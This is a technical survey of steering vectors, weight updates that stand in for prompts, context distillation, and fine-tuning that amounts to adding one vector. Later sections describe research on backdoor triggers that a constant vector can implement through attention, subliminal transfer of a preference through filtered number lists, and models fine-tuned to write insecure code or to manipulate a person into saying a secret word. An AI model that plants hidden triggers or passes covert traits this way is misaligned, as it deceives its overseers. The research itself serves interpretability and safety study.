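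### When a constant vector is a fair model of a prompt

A constant vector approximates an instruction's average effect on hidden states fairly well. For tone or personality, that average can be enough to change how a model behaves, and trained vectors at every layer can match a prompt's effect on a persona. A constant vector is a poor approximation when an instruction makes the model use different information from the same input, such as counting people instead of checking whether there are any. It also can't convey details that change from one request to the next, such as the number of sections to write.

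This limits what a steering experiment can show about a prompted model. If a difference-of-means vector makes a model flatter its users, the average shift is enough to cause flattery, but an instruction to flatter may still work mainly through something else. A more direct test would give the model the instruction, subtract the average shift from its hidden states, and check whether the flattery stops. If it continued, the parts of the prompt's effect that vary between inputs and tokens would be enough to cause it. A constant vector leaves those parts out, but a change to the weights can include them because the effect of a weight change depends on the hidden state.

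## Replacing a prompt with an equivalent change to the weights

For any single token, a change to the weights can reproduce the effect of a prompt exactly. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for that change. But the change is different for every token, and computing it requires running the model with the prompt first. A permanent change to the weights can therefore generally only approximate the prompt's effect.

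### Deriving the weight change

Consider one layer, and suppose for now that the MLP simply receives whatever attention produces. Let A(x) be the attention output for a token x without the prompt, and A(C, x) the output when a prompt C comes before it. The prompt's effect at this point is

D = A(C, x) − A(x)

The MLP first multiplies its input by a matrix W. To do without the prompt, we need a change ΔW that makes the new matrix give the same result on A(x) as the old one gives on A(C, x):

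(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves ΔW A(x) = W D. One solution is

ΔW = (W D) A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

We can check the formula by multiplying it by A(x). The row A(x)ᵀ times the column A(x) equals |A(x)|², which cancels and leaves W D. The rest of the MLP then receives the same input as it would with the prompt. The formula requires only that A(x) is not zero.

The update has the form of a rank-1 LoRA. Other updates would work too, because adding any matrix that maps A(x) to zero changes nothing for this token. Dherin and colleagues prove that theirs has the smallest sum of squared entries. It has no effect on inputs orthogonal to A(x).

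For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Suppose the prompt changes the attention output from A(x) = (1, 0) to A(C, x) = (1, 1), so that D = (0, 1). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + ΔW has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), as required. But if another token x′ has A(x′) = (0, 1), the result is still (0, 1), even if the prompt would have changed it, so the update has to be recomputed for every token.

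One matrix can sometimes serve several tokens. If the prompt would have moved x′ to (1, 1) as well, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) gives the right answer for both. These two requirements fix all four entries of the matrix, so a third token with attention output (1, 1) comes out as (2, 2). That is wrong if the prompt would have moved it to (1, 2), for example.

### The part that bypasses the MLP

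So far, the derivation has left out the residual stream. If A(x) now stands for the stream just after attention, the layer's output is

A(x) + MLP(A(x))

The weight update corrects the second term, but D is still missing from the first. Dherin and colleagues therefore add D to the MLP's final bias, a fixed vector that the MLP adds to its output. In the example, the stream carries (1, 0) past the MLP, and the extra (0, 1) from the bias brings it to (1, 1).

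The extra term is a steering vector for one token. Adding D between attention and the MLP would reproduce the prompt's full effect without changing any weights, since A(x) + D = A(C, x). The weight update is another way of writing the difference that a prompt makes to each token. Heyman and Vandeputte treated this difference as steering with a new vector for each token.

Repeating the procedure layer by layer makes the token's hidden state match the prompted one at the end of every layer, although the two states still differ by D between attention and the MLP. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression and found that the layer outputs agreed to within about a millionth.

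### Llama, Gemma and other current designs

Llama and Gemma models have no final bias to absorb D. They also normalise the state before the MLP, and their MLPs multiply the input by two matrices instead of one. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to these designs. Each of the two input matrices gets its own rank-1 update, computed from the normalised states.

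Which weights to change depends on the model. In Llama, the MLP ends by multiplying a vector y by an output matrix, and adding D yᵀ / |y|² to that matrix adds D to the result. Gemma normalises the MLP's output and then multiplies each entry by a trained scale, so changing the scales can add D instead. If an entry of the normalised output is h and the matching entry of D is d, the scale has to change by d/h, which can be very large. For example, if d = 0.5 and h = 0.001, the change is 500.

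Goldwaser and colleagues tested the formulas on Gemma 3 1B with five prompts. For each new token, they computed a weight update to replace the prompt and all the text generated so far, then compared the updated model's prediction with the original model's. They always continued with the original model's token, so mistakes could not build up. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two models chose the same token every time. In a common 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and on all of them when the researchers used a version of the update that mostly avoids the division. For Falcon 7B, which doesn't normalise the MLP's output, the original and updated models agreed on every token in both formats.

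In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Innocenti and Achour (2025) separately extended the formula to every token position and every layer of a standard transformer with biases. They confirmed it in small five-layer transformers trained on linear regression. Their result covers generating one token, and they leave longer answers to later work.

### How much the identity explains

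The researchers are cautious about what an exact match shows about how prompts work. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that each update holds only for one particular history. If the model keeps writing with the same update, the attention values of the new tokens disrupt the match. An equivalent update can also exist without the model computing it. Dherin and colleagues likewise describe the update as a computation that never takes place on the hardware.

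The algebra also works wherever D comes from, including a model with random weights or one that uses a recurrent network in place of attention. In the version by Innocenti and Achour, the right update even makes the last token, processed alone, produce the output from an earlier position in the text. A formula that can do this could produce almost any output, so the numerical checks mainly confirm the arithmetic.

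Dherin and colleagues also suggest that rank-1 matrices may be central to how language models organise information, partly because other researchers have changed facts in models with rank-1 edits. Their formula only weakly supports this, because a rank-1 update is always enough to match a single vector, however the model is organised.

How D varies from token to token could be informative. If the updates for different tokens were nearly compatible, a single change to the weights would have almost the same effect as the prompt.

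### Is in-context learning gradient descent?

An older and stronger claim is that a model learns from examples in its prompt by gradient descent, the method used to train it. The case for this is clearest in linear regression. Suppose we predict y as ωx and start from ω₀. One step of gradient descent on the squared errors, with step size η, gives

ω₁ = ω₀ + η × sum over examples of (yᵢ − ω₀xᵢ) xᵢ

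so the prediction for a new x is

ω₁x = ω₀x + η × sum over examples of (yᵢ − ω₀xᵢ)(xᵢx)

The last sum has the form of attention without the softmax. Each example contributes its error, weighted by the product of its input and the new input. If ω₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), then ω₁ = 1 and the prediction for x = 3 is 3. The attention sum, 0.1 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), is also 3.

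Dherin and colleagues recount that von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that simplified transformers trained on regression problems learn to make gradient-descent updates. In their own regression experiments, Dherin and colleagues found that the implicit weight updates pointed in much the same direction as the updates from real training on the same examples. They also show that the implicit updates in any model can be written as gradient steps, but they acknowledge that this is pure algebra. Any sequence of changes to a matrix can be written that way if you can choose a new loss function at each step.

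Evidence from real language models gives much less support to the idea that in-context learning works by gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained transformers learn in-context by gradient descent?*, compared the two in LLaMA 7B and found that they changed the output probabilities differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning and gradient descent revisited*, found that even untrained models scored about as well on the similarity measures that earlier work had used to support the claim. Gradient descent on random labels should also teach a model random answers, but Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels in the examples did little harm. Later work suggests, though, that larger models do learn from switched labels. Gradient descent is therefore a possible mechanism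 in small models built or trained for it, but it remains unproven in ordinary language models.

### One update for all tokens

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a single update that would approximate a prompt's effect on every token. They ran Gemma 3 1B on a few examples with and without an instruction and recorded the attention outputs. If aᵢ is the output for token i without the instruction and Dᵢ is the instruction's effect, the best fixed vector is the average of the Dᵢ. That is a difference-of-means steering vector, here with a precise justification: no other constant has a smaller total squared error. The best fixed matrix M minimises

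sum over tokens of |M aᵢ − W Dᵢ|²

and, when there is enough data for a unique solution, it equals

M = [sum of W Dᵢ aᵢᵀ] × [sum of aᵢ aᵢᵀ]⁻¹

The method applies these changes one layer at a time. The table compares the original model given the prompt with the altered model given no prompt. The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

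| Task | With the prompt | With altered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three digits | 100 | 100 |
| French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Capitals of countries | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Looking up one of 32 invented dictionary entries | 100 | 91 |

The altered model also rewrote toxic sentences politely. It reduced toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% with the prompt, although its rewrites kept slightly less of the original meaning.

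When Mazzawi and colleagues asked for the dictionary entries using wording they had not used to compute the update, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7%. With only four entries, it was 83.3%. The update had partly fitted the wording of the questions, which is a risk when a flexible matrix learns from a small sample. The poor result on capitals is harder to explain, since the instruction is the same for every country. The researchers used only five examples for that task, compared with ten for translation, which may be relevant.

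### Training a model to do without its prompt

Context distillation, a more direct method, trains the model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) traces the method to work by Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) explains that a "student" without the prompt is trained to match a "teacher" that sees it, and that the two are usually copies of the same model.

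In the version described by *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes a reply without the prompt, and training reduces the average of

log [student's probability of the reply / teacher's probability of the reply]

over the student's replies. This average is zero when both assign the same probability to everything the model might write. The formula compares only outputs, not hidden states.

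*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a prompt's benefit remains after a change to the weights replaces it, and what happens when the prompt is added back. The paper covers 14 combinations of models and tasks. The tasks include medical questions and two small puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. The prompts gave instructions or hints about how to play. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly or games won.

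| Model and task | Original | Original with prompt | Distilled | Distilled with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 65.8 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 60.0 | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, medical questions | 51.4 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 5.5 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, FrozenLake | 65.6 | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 |

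On the medical questions, distillation preserved at least three-quarters of the prompt's benefit. On Sokoban, the distilled model did better than the prompted one, while on FrozenLake it gained nothing. Restoring the prompt made the distilled model clearly worse in 8 of the 14 combinations. On FrozenLake, for example, it turned 41% of the distilled model's wins into losses. Each combination had only one training run.

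Average scores can hide which habits a model has learned. *Harness-Zero* (2026) describes an attempt to train an agent to work without its harness (the tools, notes and instructions that surround a model while it works). The researchers checked whether the trained model had picked up habits that the original model showed on a task only when it had the harness. On spreadsheet tasks, the trained model inspected the file before editing it in all 32 relevant cases, but ran a final script in only 52 of 75.

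Context distillation needs a separate training run for every new prompt. *Doc-to-LoRA* and *Encode Once, Answer Many* aim to avoid this by training a system once to convert any new text, including documents full of facts, into a form the model can use without rereading the original.

Training can also replace a prompt without imitating it. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, trained two vectors and added them to the embeddings of the tokens already in the prompt. They added one to the last token and the words that introduce the answer, and the other to most of the remaining tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model, which takes images as well as text, the two vectors contain 8,192 trained numbers in total. On a benchmark of questions about pictures, the model's accuracy was 27.7% without examples, 68.6% with eight examples in the prompt and 76.1% with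 the vectors. The vectors learned from 1,000 correct answers and did better than the examples they replaced, so they can hardly have reproduced the examples' effect exactly. Ding and colleagues think that the vectors mainly draw out answers the model already has, partly by setting the format.

### Do the hidden states match?

Most of this work on lasting replacements reports only the model's behaviour. Mazzawi and colleagues fitted their weight updates to attention outputs but report only how well the altered model performed, not how close its internal states came to those of the prompted model.

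Wang and colleagues compared hidden states in Qwen3 4B on 16 Sokoban games. They fed the same reply through a model with and without the prompt and calculated the cosine similarity at each layer. In the original model, the two sets of states became less similar from the middle layers onwards, and distillation reduced this difference. When the researchers also trained the distilled model to give the same answers with and without the prompt, the similarity rose above about 0.997 at every layer, and restoring the prompt did much less harm.

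A similarity of 0.997 shows that the prompt hardly affects the distilled model any more. It doesn't show that the model is in the state the prompt used to produce, because both sets of states come from the distilled model. Testing that would require comparing the distilled model without the prompt to the original model with it.

The harm from restoring a prompt doesn't settle the question either, because it could occur even when the match is perfect. Suppose a prompt moves a hidden state by p, and distillation changes the weights so that the state moves by p without the prompt. If restoring the prompt adds another p, the state moves by 2p, which could make the model worse, just as overly strong steering can.

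*IA2* (2025) provides a more suitable measure: the token-by-token cosine similarity between a model's activations with examples in its prompt and its activations with different weights and no examples. Its training method uses the activations with examples as a target for those without, in addition to training on the answers.

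## Fine-tuning runs that amount to adding one vector

In some fine-tuning runs, most of what the model learns amounts to adding one vector to its hidden states at about the same strength whatever the text, even though a change to the weights can affect every token differently. Fine-tuning is then nearly the same intervention as steering, at least at the layer where they act.

### When a weight change acts like a constant

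A rank-1 LoRA adds b(a·x) to a layer's output, so it is equivalent to adding a steering vector only on inputs x for which a·x is constant. If a·x is 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 at three tokens, adding 2b at each token closely matches the LoRA. If the values are 2, 0 and −2, the LoRA still adds only multiples of b, but they average to zero and no constant vector can replace it.

A nearly constant amount can arise quite easily. Split each input into the average x̄ of all inputs and a remainder e that is particular to it:

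a·x = a·x̄ + a·e

If the average is large and training aligns a with it, the first term dominates and the LoRA behaves like a fixed bias. At higher ranks the update is a sum, b₁(a₁·x) + … + bᵣ(aᵣ·x). *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats this sum as several steering directions, each with a strength that depends on the input.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put all these methods into one formula. A linear layer with weights W and bias c computes Wx + c, and an intervention turns this into

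(W + m₁ΔW)x + (c + m₂Δc)

where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. The output changes by m₁ΔWx + m₂Δc. Ordinary fine-tuning can change both W and c, LoRA restricts ΔW to a low-rank matrix, and steering changes only c. In this formula, a steering vector is a trained bias and nothing more.

Xu and colleagues trained all three kinds of change at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then varied the strength. The log-odds of an answer expressing the target trait over one expressing its opposite followed similar curves each time, rising in a straight line at first, then bending and flattening out. The probability of giving one of the two answers, which they use as a measure of general competence, was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions.

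The similar curves are weak evidence that the methods do the same thing inside the model. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and normalisation limits the effect of any very large change. The formula fitted to the log-odds also has nine adjustable parameters when it covers both positive and negative strengths.

A vector's effect depends heavily on how it is made. On a psychopathy questionnaire where the unmodified models scored 50%, difference-of-means vectors reached only 53% for Gemma and 55% for Qwen. Trained vectors reached between 88% and 99%, and trained weights between 96% and 100%. A fine-tuning run may therefore amount to adding one vector, but a different one from the difference of means.

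### Disguised cities and a taste for risk

The clearest evidence comes from a puzzling ability called out-of-context reasoning, in which a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that its training examples only imply. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied it in Gemma 3 12B with four tasks that other researchers had devised:

- In the risk task, the model learns to pick the risky option (or, in another version, the safe one) in many invented situations. No example labels the options. The test is whether the model then describes itself as risky or safe.
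- In the city task, it learns distances and compass directions between a disguised city, such as "City 12345", and real ones. It then has to name the city and answer questions about it.
- In the function task, it learns the outputs of a Python function with a random six-letter name, and then has to describe the function in words and code.
- In the backdoor task, it learns to choose the risky option only when the prompt contains a trigger. The test is whether it reports having such a trigger.

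Wang and colleagues first trained a rank-64 LoRA on the MLPs of every layer, then one on a single layer's MLP. The single-layer version was often enough. On the risk task, it did as well as the full version when trained at around layers 20 to 30. On the city and function tasks, it did much better, because the full version hardly passed the tests. They suggest that training one layer avoids overfitting.

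To see what the single-layer LoRA added, they recorded the added vector at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, then compared all 780 pairs of vectors. The absolute cosine similarity was nearly always close to 1, so the LoRA used essentially one direction across both texts, though its rank of 64 allowed up to 64. They did not include the backdoor task in this comparison.

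This finding is only about direction, because cosine similarity ignores length and taking its absolute value hides the sign. The LoRA with amounts of 2, 0 and −2 would pass this test almost as well as the one with 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9. Wang and colleagues tested separately whether a constant vector could replace the LoRA. They took either the main direction of the 20 vectors or the average of the vectors after scaling each to length one. They then set its strength to the LoRA's average strength along that direction and steered the original model with it. On the function task, these vectors worked at early layers but varied more and generalised less well than the LoRA.

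Vectors trained from scratch did better, matching or beating the LoRA on the tests for every task except the backdoor. But Wang and colleagues chose where to add them. On the risk task they added the vector only at the last token before the answer, and on the city and function tasks only at the tokens of the code name. A vector added only at "City 12345" is constant in strength, but the choice of tokens builds in a condition that the LoRA was not given.

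Their explanation for the surprising generalisation is that the model already has a representation of a concept, such as caution or London, which many of its later computations use. Training on a narrow task finds a vector that activates this representation, which changes those other computations too. Some of the vectors support this explanation. Among the tokens closest to one extracted "safe" vector were "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in Chinese and Japanese. However, the vector for Tokyo was not close to any meaningful group of tokens.

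### Equal behaviour without an equal direction

The obvious steering vector for a disguised city is the average state for "London" minus the state for "City 12345". It works well at early layers, but the trained vectors were nearly at right angles to it. On the function task, a trained vector was no closer to the obvious vector for its own function than to those for other functions.

The trained vectors also pointed in different directions from one another. Wang and colleagues trained a vector for the same function five times with different random seeds, and the results had low cosine similarities even though they produced the same behaviour. It would therefore be a mistake to treat any one of them as the model's representation of the function.

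The vectors may still share the part that matters. Suppose that two of them are u + n₁ and u + n₂, where u produces the behaviour and the n's have no effect. If the n's are unrelated, at right angles to u and three times as long, then

cos = |u|² / (|u|² + 9|u|²) = 0.1

The vectors look almost unrelated, although they work for the same reason. Part of the difference could come from how training starts. Wang and colleagues started with a random vector of length one and did nothing to shrink the parts that training did not change.

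Direction seems to have mattered more for the mathematics vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained, which started at zero. They also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, constrained to be at right angles to the originals, and neither did as well as the original.

In experiments with two models and five traits, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that geometrically distinct steering vectors had the same effect on behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show which direction represents a concept. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied the parts of the model that respond to vectors for refusal. Vectors made by different methods but added at the same layer worked through interchangeable sets of components. Setting 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero preserved most of its effect,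 and the methods agreed on some of the entries that mattered.

A useful constant vector can be far from the average change that training makes, as a study of image generators shows. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied six diffusion transformers that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning. These models turn random noise into a picture over many steps. The researchers froze each original model and fitted a set of constant vectors to make its outputs match those of the improved version. The vectors were the same for every prompt and every token in a stream.

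These fitted vectors recovered 90% to 96% of the improvement in each of the six models. Vectors made by averaging the differences between the two models' hidden states, with no fitting, recovered only 12% to 79%. On a task that required legible text in the picture, Meral and colleagues removed the component of the fitted vectors that lay along the averaged ones, and the remainder still kept 96% of the gain. Most of the gain on that task therefore did not depend on the average difference in states.

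Even so, the fitted vectors and the original training both seem to work mainly by changing the prompt representations that the image tokens read. In one model, most of the gain from either disappeared when the image tokens could read only the original model's representations of the prompt. The added vector is the same for every prompt, so anything specific to the requested words must come from the frozen model.

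### A condition inside a constant vector

In the backdoor task, adding the same vector to the last token, whatever the prompt, gave nearly perfect results on new examples of the kind used in training. This is surprising because the model has to behave differently when a trigger is present, which seems impossible to achieve with a constant vector.

Attention offers a way to do this. The last token's attention to token j depends on the product of its query and that token's key, kⱼ. If W_Q is the matrix that produces queries, adding v to the state x gives, apart from normalisation,

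W_Q(x + v)·kⱼ = W_Qx·kⱼ + W_Qv·kⱼ

The second term is large only for tokens whose keys align with W_Qv. If the trigger is such a token, the model attends to it more when it is present, and has no such token to attend to when it is absent. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the last token's queries in the steered run with those from the unsteered model. When they did this at every layer, the trigger stopped working. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

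Some steering vectors mostly change the information that attention moves between tokens, rather than which tokens the model attends to. Cheng and colleagues found such vectors for steering refusals. When they froze all the attention weights during steering, performance fell by only 8.83% across three model families.

The backdoor experiment failed at its original purpose, since neither the LoRA nor the vector made the model report that it had a trigger. Both did worse on that test than the original model. The experiment shows that a constant vector can produce conditional behaviour, but it doesn't show whether such a vector can give a model knowledge of that behaviour.

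### Models that describe what they were trained to do

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the risk experiment with a smaller LoRA and added two other behaviours. They used Gemma 2 9B for the risk task, trained Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B to write insecure code, and trained Gemma 2 27B to play Make Me Say, a game in which it has to get a person to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring"). They then asked the models about themselves, for instance whether their code was secure. The table shows the percentage of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly.

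| Intervention | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-rank LoRA, all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Vector extracted from the LoRA | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A rank-1 LoRA can only add multiples of b, so finding a single direction in it is expected. The more informative result is that the multiple hardly matters. Fixing it at one value lowered scores by at most 9 points, and a vector trained directly did no worse than the rank-1 LoRA. The word game was the exception, because the larger LoRA still outperformed every one-direction method.

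A model's knowledge of its own behaviour turned out to be specific to the task. Bozoukov and colleagues trained copies of the Qwen model on the risk and insecure code tasks, and the resulting vectors had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Vectors from one task also did little on the other, where at most 22% of answers counted as self-aware. The low cosines alone would have been weak evidence, because vectors with the same function can also differ a lot, but the failure to transfer is a behavioural result. It suggests that each vector makes the model represent a particular trait, which it can then report, rather than switching on a general capacity for self-knowledge.

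### Training on a prompted model's output

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a case where fine-tuning adds nearly the same vector as a prompt does on average. They told a "teacher" model in its prompt that it loved cats, had it write lists of numbers, and filtered out any references to cats. They then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on those numbers. The student came to prefer cats, an effect known as subliminal learning.

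Let h be the original model's hidden state and h′ the student's. The two average shifts are

v(prompt) = average of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

v(training) = average of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)]

The cosine between v(prompt) and v(training) rose steadily during training, but it stayed near 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher. Steering the original model with v(training) made it express the preference. Restoring the original model's value along that one direction in the trained student removed more than half of the effect. Removing v(prompt) from the teacher's states while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the preference from passing to the student.

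Across 16 animals, the preferences that Blank and colleagues could produce by steering were mostly the ones that students picked up, and the four that steering never produced did not transfer at all. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, students learned the vector more weakly and less consistently, and the preference did not transfer. A low-rank update may favour a one-vector solution that full fine-tuning would not find, which is a reason for caution about the other LoRA results. The image-generator results ease this concern somewhat, because one of the six generators had all its weights retrained and constant vectors still recovered 96% of its gain.

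These vectors point in similar directions and those of Wang and colleagues did not, but the two papers made different comparisons. Blank and colleagues compared measured shifts in hidden states, averaged over all layers, rather than the vectors that training added at one layer. Their measure therefore gives less weight to any part of a trained vector that later layers don't use.

### Traces of training in unrelated text

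Fine-tuning can add a constant shift to a model's hidden states alongside other changes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as treating invented facts about baking cakes as true, giving risky financial advice or hiding a secret word. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer hidden states at each of the first five tokens.

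These average differences revealed what the model had been trained on, even though the texts were unrelated to the training topic. When Minder and colleagues converted the differences into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to that topic. They also scaled up the differences and added them to the fine-tuned model's states. With this change, a model trained to express a love of cats wrote about "cozy cat coffee" when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

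To measure how informative the differences were, they gave the differences to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. Without the differences, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The steering in this study pushed the fine-tuned model further in a direction it had already moved, so the result doesn't show that adding the vector to the original model would reproduce the fine-tuned one. In a more direct test, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned state's component along the average difference with the original model's component. Predictions of the training documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text got better in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the constant shift had been helping with the training data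 at the expense of other text. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that almost any such replacement made its predictions worse.

The researchers regard this as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so on other subjects. Mixing in ordinary text adds that penalty. One ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. However, the mixing sometimes made the model learn the intended facts less well. Broad training of the kind used to make chat models left little or no detectable trace.

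Fine-tuning is probably more likely to amount to adding one vector when the training examples all have something in common than when they are varied. Most of the tasks in these experiments use examples that all share a topic, a taste or an attitude to risk.

### Mathematics with one vector per layer

Mathematics is a harder test because the right next step differs from problem to problem. Sinii and colleagues' first study, on bias-only adaptation, used reinforcement learning to train one constant vector for each layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 131,000 numbers, compared with the model's 8 billion weights. They compared this method with a rank-4 LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy for models trained and tested on the same dataset, either the grade-school problems of GSM8K or the harder ones of MATH.

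| Dataset and model | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
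| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors account for most of the improvement in all eight rows, though in five of them they score 5 to 7 points below full fine-tuning. Some of the improvement is probably due to format, since training rewarded only correct answers placed in a box, and scores near zero suggest that the untrained models seldom used one.

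In those five rows, LoRA makes up between about 40% and 85% of the shortfall, with the best results for the mathematics model, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always closes the remaining gap. The improvement still suggests that LoRA provides something a constant vector can't, since its effect can vary from token to token. LoRA also has more trainable parameters, and the comparison doesn't separate the two advantages.

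Similar scores also don't show that the steered and fully trained models reach their answers in the same way. At the last layer, for example, such a vector acts largely as a bias on the first word. The vectors partly carry over to related models. In their later study, Sinii and colleagues put vectors trained on the base Qwen2.5 1.5B into its chat version and got 94% of the gain produced by the chat version's own vectors. But in the 7-billion-parameter family, vectors from the mathematics model made the chat version perform worse than it did with no vectors.

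### Where weight changes and steering come apart

The experiments so far test whether a vector is enough in practice. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues analyze what each method can do in principle. They start with an MLP that computes W₂φ(W₁h), where φ is the nonlinear function, and make a first-order comparison, which means they consider changes so small that products of them can be ignored.

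Adding a small vector s to the input h changes the output by about

W₂DW₁s

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of φ at each of the MLP's inner numbers. Changing the two weight matrices by ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ changes it by about

W₂DΔW₁h + ΔW₂φ(W₁h)

The first term has the same form as the steering effect, and the two are equal if W₁s = ΔW₁h. But ΔW₁h depends on h, so s generally has to depend on it too. The second term has no counterpart in steering the MLP's input. For example, if an MLP writes only to the first of two numbers in the hidden state, changing W₂ can make it write to the second, which no change to its input can do. The same extra term appears for the gated MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

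In a real model, W₂ can usually produce output in any direction, so a shift chosen separately for each token might still reproduce that term, but a fixed shift generally can't. Steering the MLP's output avoids this problem but leaves out the hidden state that bypasses the MLP. Adila and colleagues found that the MLP accounted for only 40% to 70% of the size of a layer's output in one Llama model. They therefore recommend steering at the end of each layer, after the MLP's output has joined the residual stream.

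Even there, each method can express functions the other can't, as Adila and colleagues prove for a single layer whose inner features F(x) are held fixed. For example, suppose x is a single number and F(x) is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The layer computes x + F(x), and we want it to compute 2x + F(x) instead.

Fine-tuning the output weight gives x + αF(x). At x = −1, F(x) = 0, so the output is −1 for any α, but the target is −2. Steering here multiplies the whole output, giving β(x + F(x)). Matching the target takes β = 2 at x = −1 and β = 1.5 at x = 1, so no single value works. Combining the two methods gives β(x + αF(x)), which matches the target exactly when β = 2 and α = 0.5. A full model has more freedom, because training can also change F and later layers can compensate.

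In practice, a LoRA and a steering module tend to make overlapping changes unless they are constrained. When trained together in Llama 3.2 1B, both moved the hidden states in similar directions. Forcing those directions to be perpendicular improved results on some benchmarks. The combination outperformed either one alone in six of nine tests, but it also had more trainable parameters.

The headline result is that steering at the end of every layer came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning, averaged over six benchmarks, while training about 0.04% as many numbers as the model has weights. This is not a result about steering vectors in the usual sense. The method changes a state h to

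h + Bφ(Ah)

where A and B are small trained matrices and φ is either a nonlinear function or, in this comparison, nothing at all. The addition depends on h. It is much closer to a LoRA attached to the residual stream than to a vector that stays the same for every text.

Adila and colleagues also tested the constant version, with one vector per layer. On average, it scored about 1.5 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. The gap varied widely between tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, constant vectors matched full fine-tuning on yes-or-no reading questions (91.7% against 91.6%). On ListOps, which requires working through long nested expressions, they reached 65.3% with Qwen3 4B, compared with 77.1% for full fine-tuning. Accuracy there was no better (63.6%) when the strength of a single direction depended on the input, but it rose to 74.0% with eight such directions.

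## The same task set by instruction, by examples and by fine-tuning

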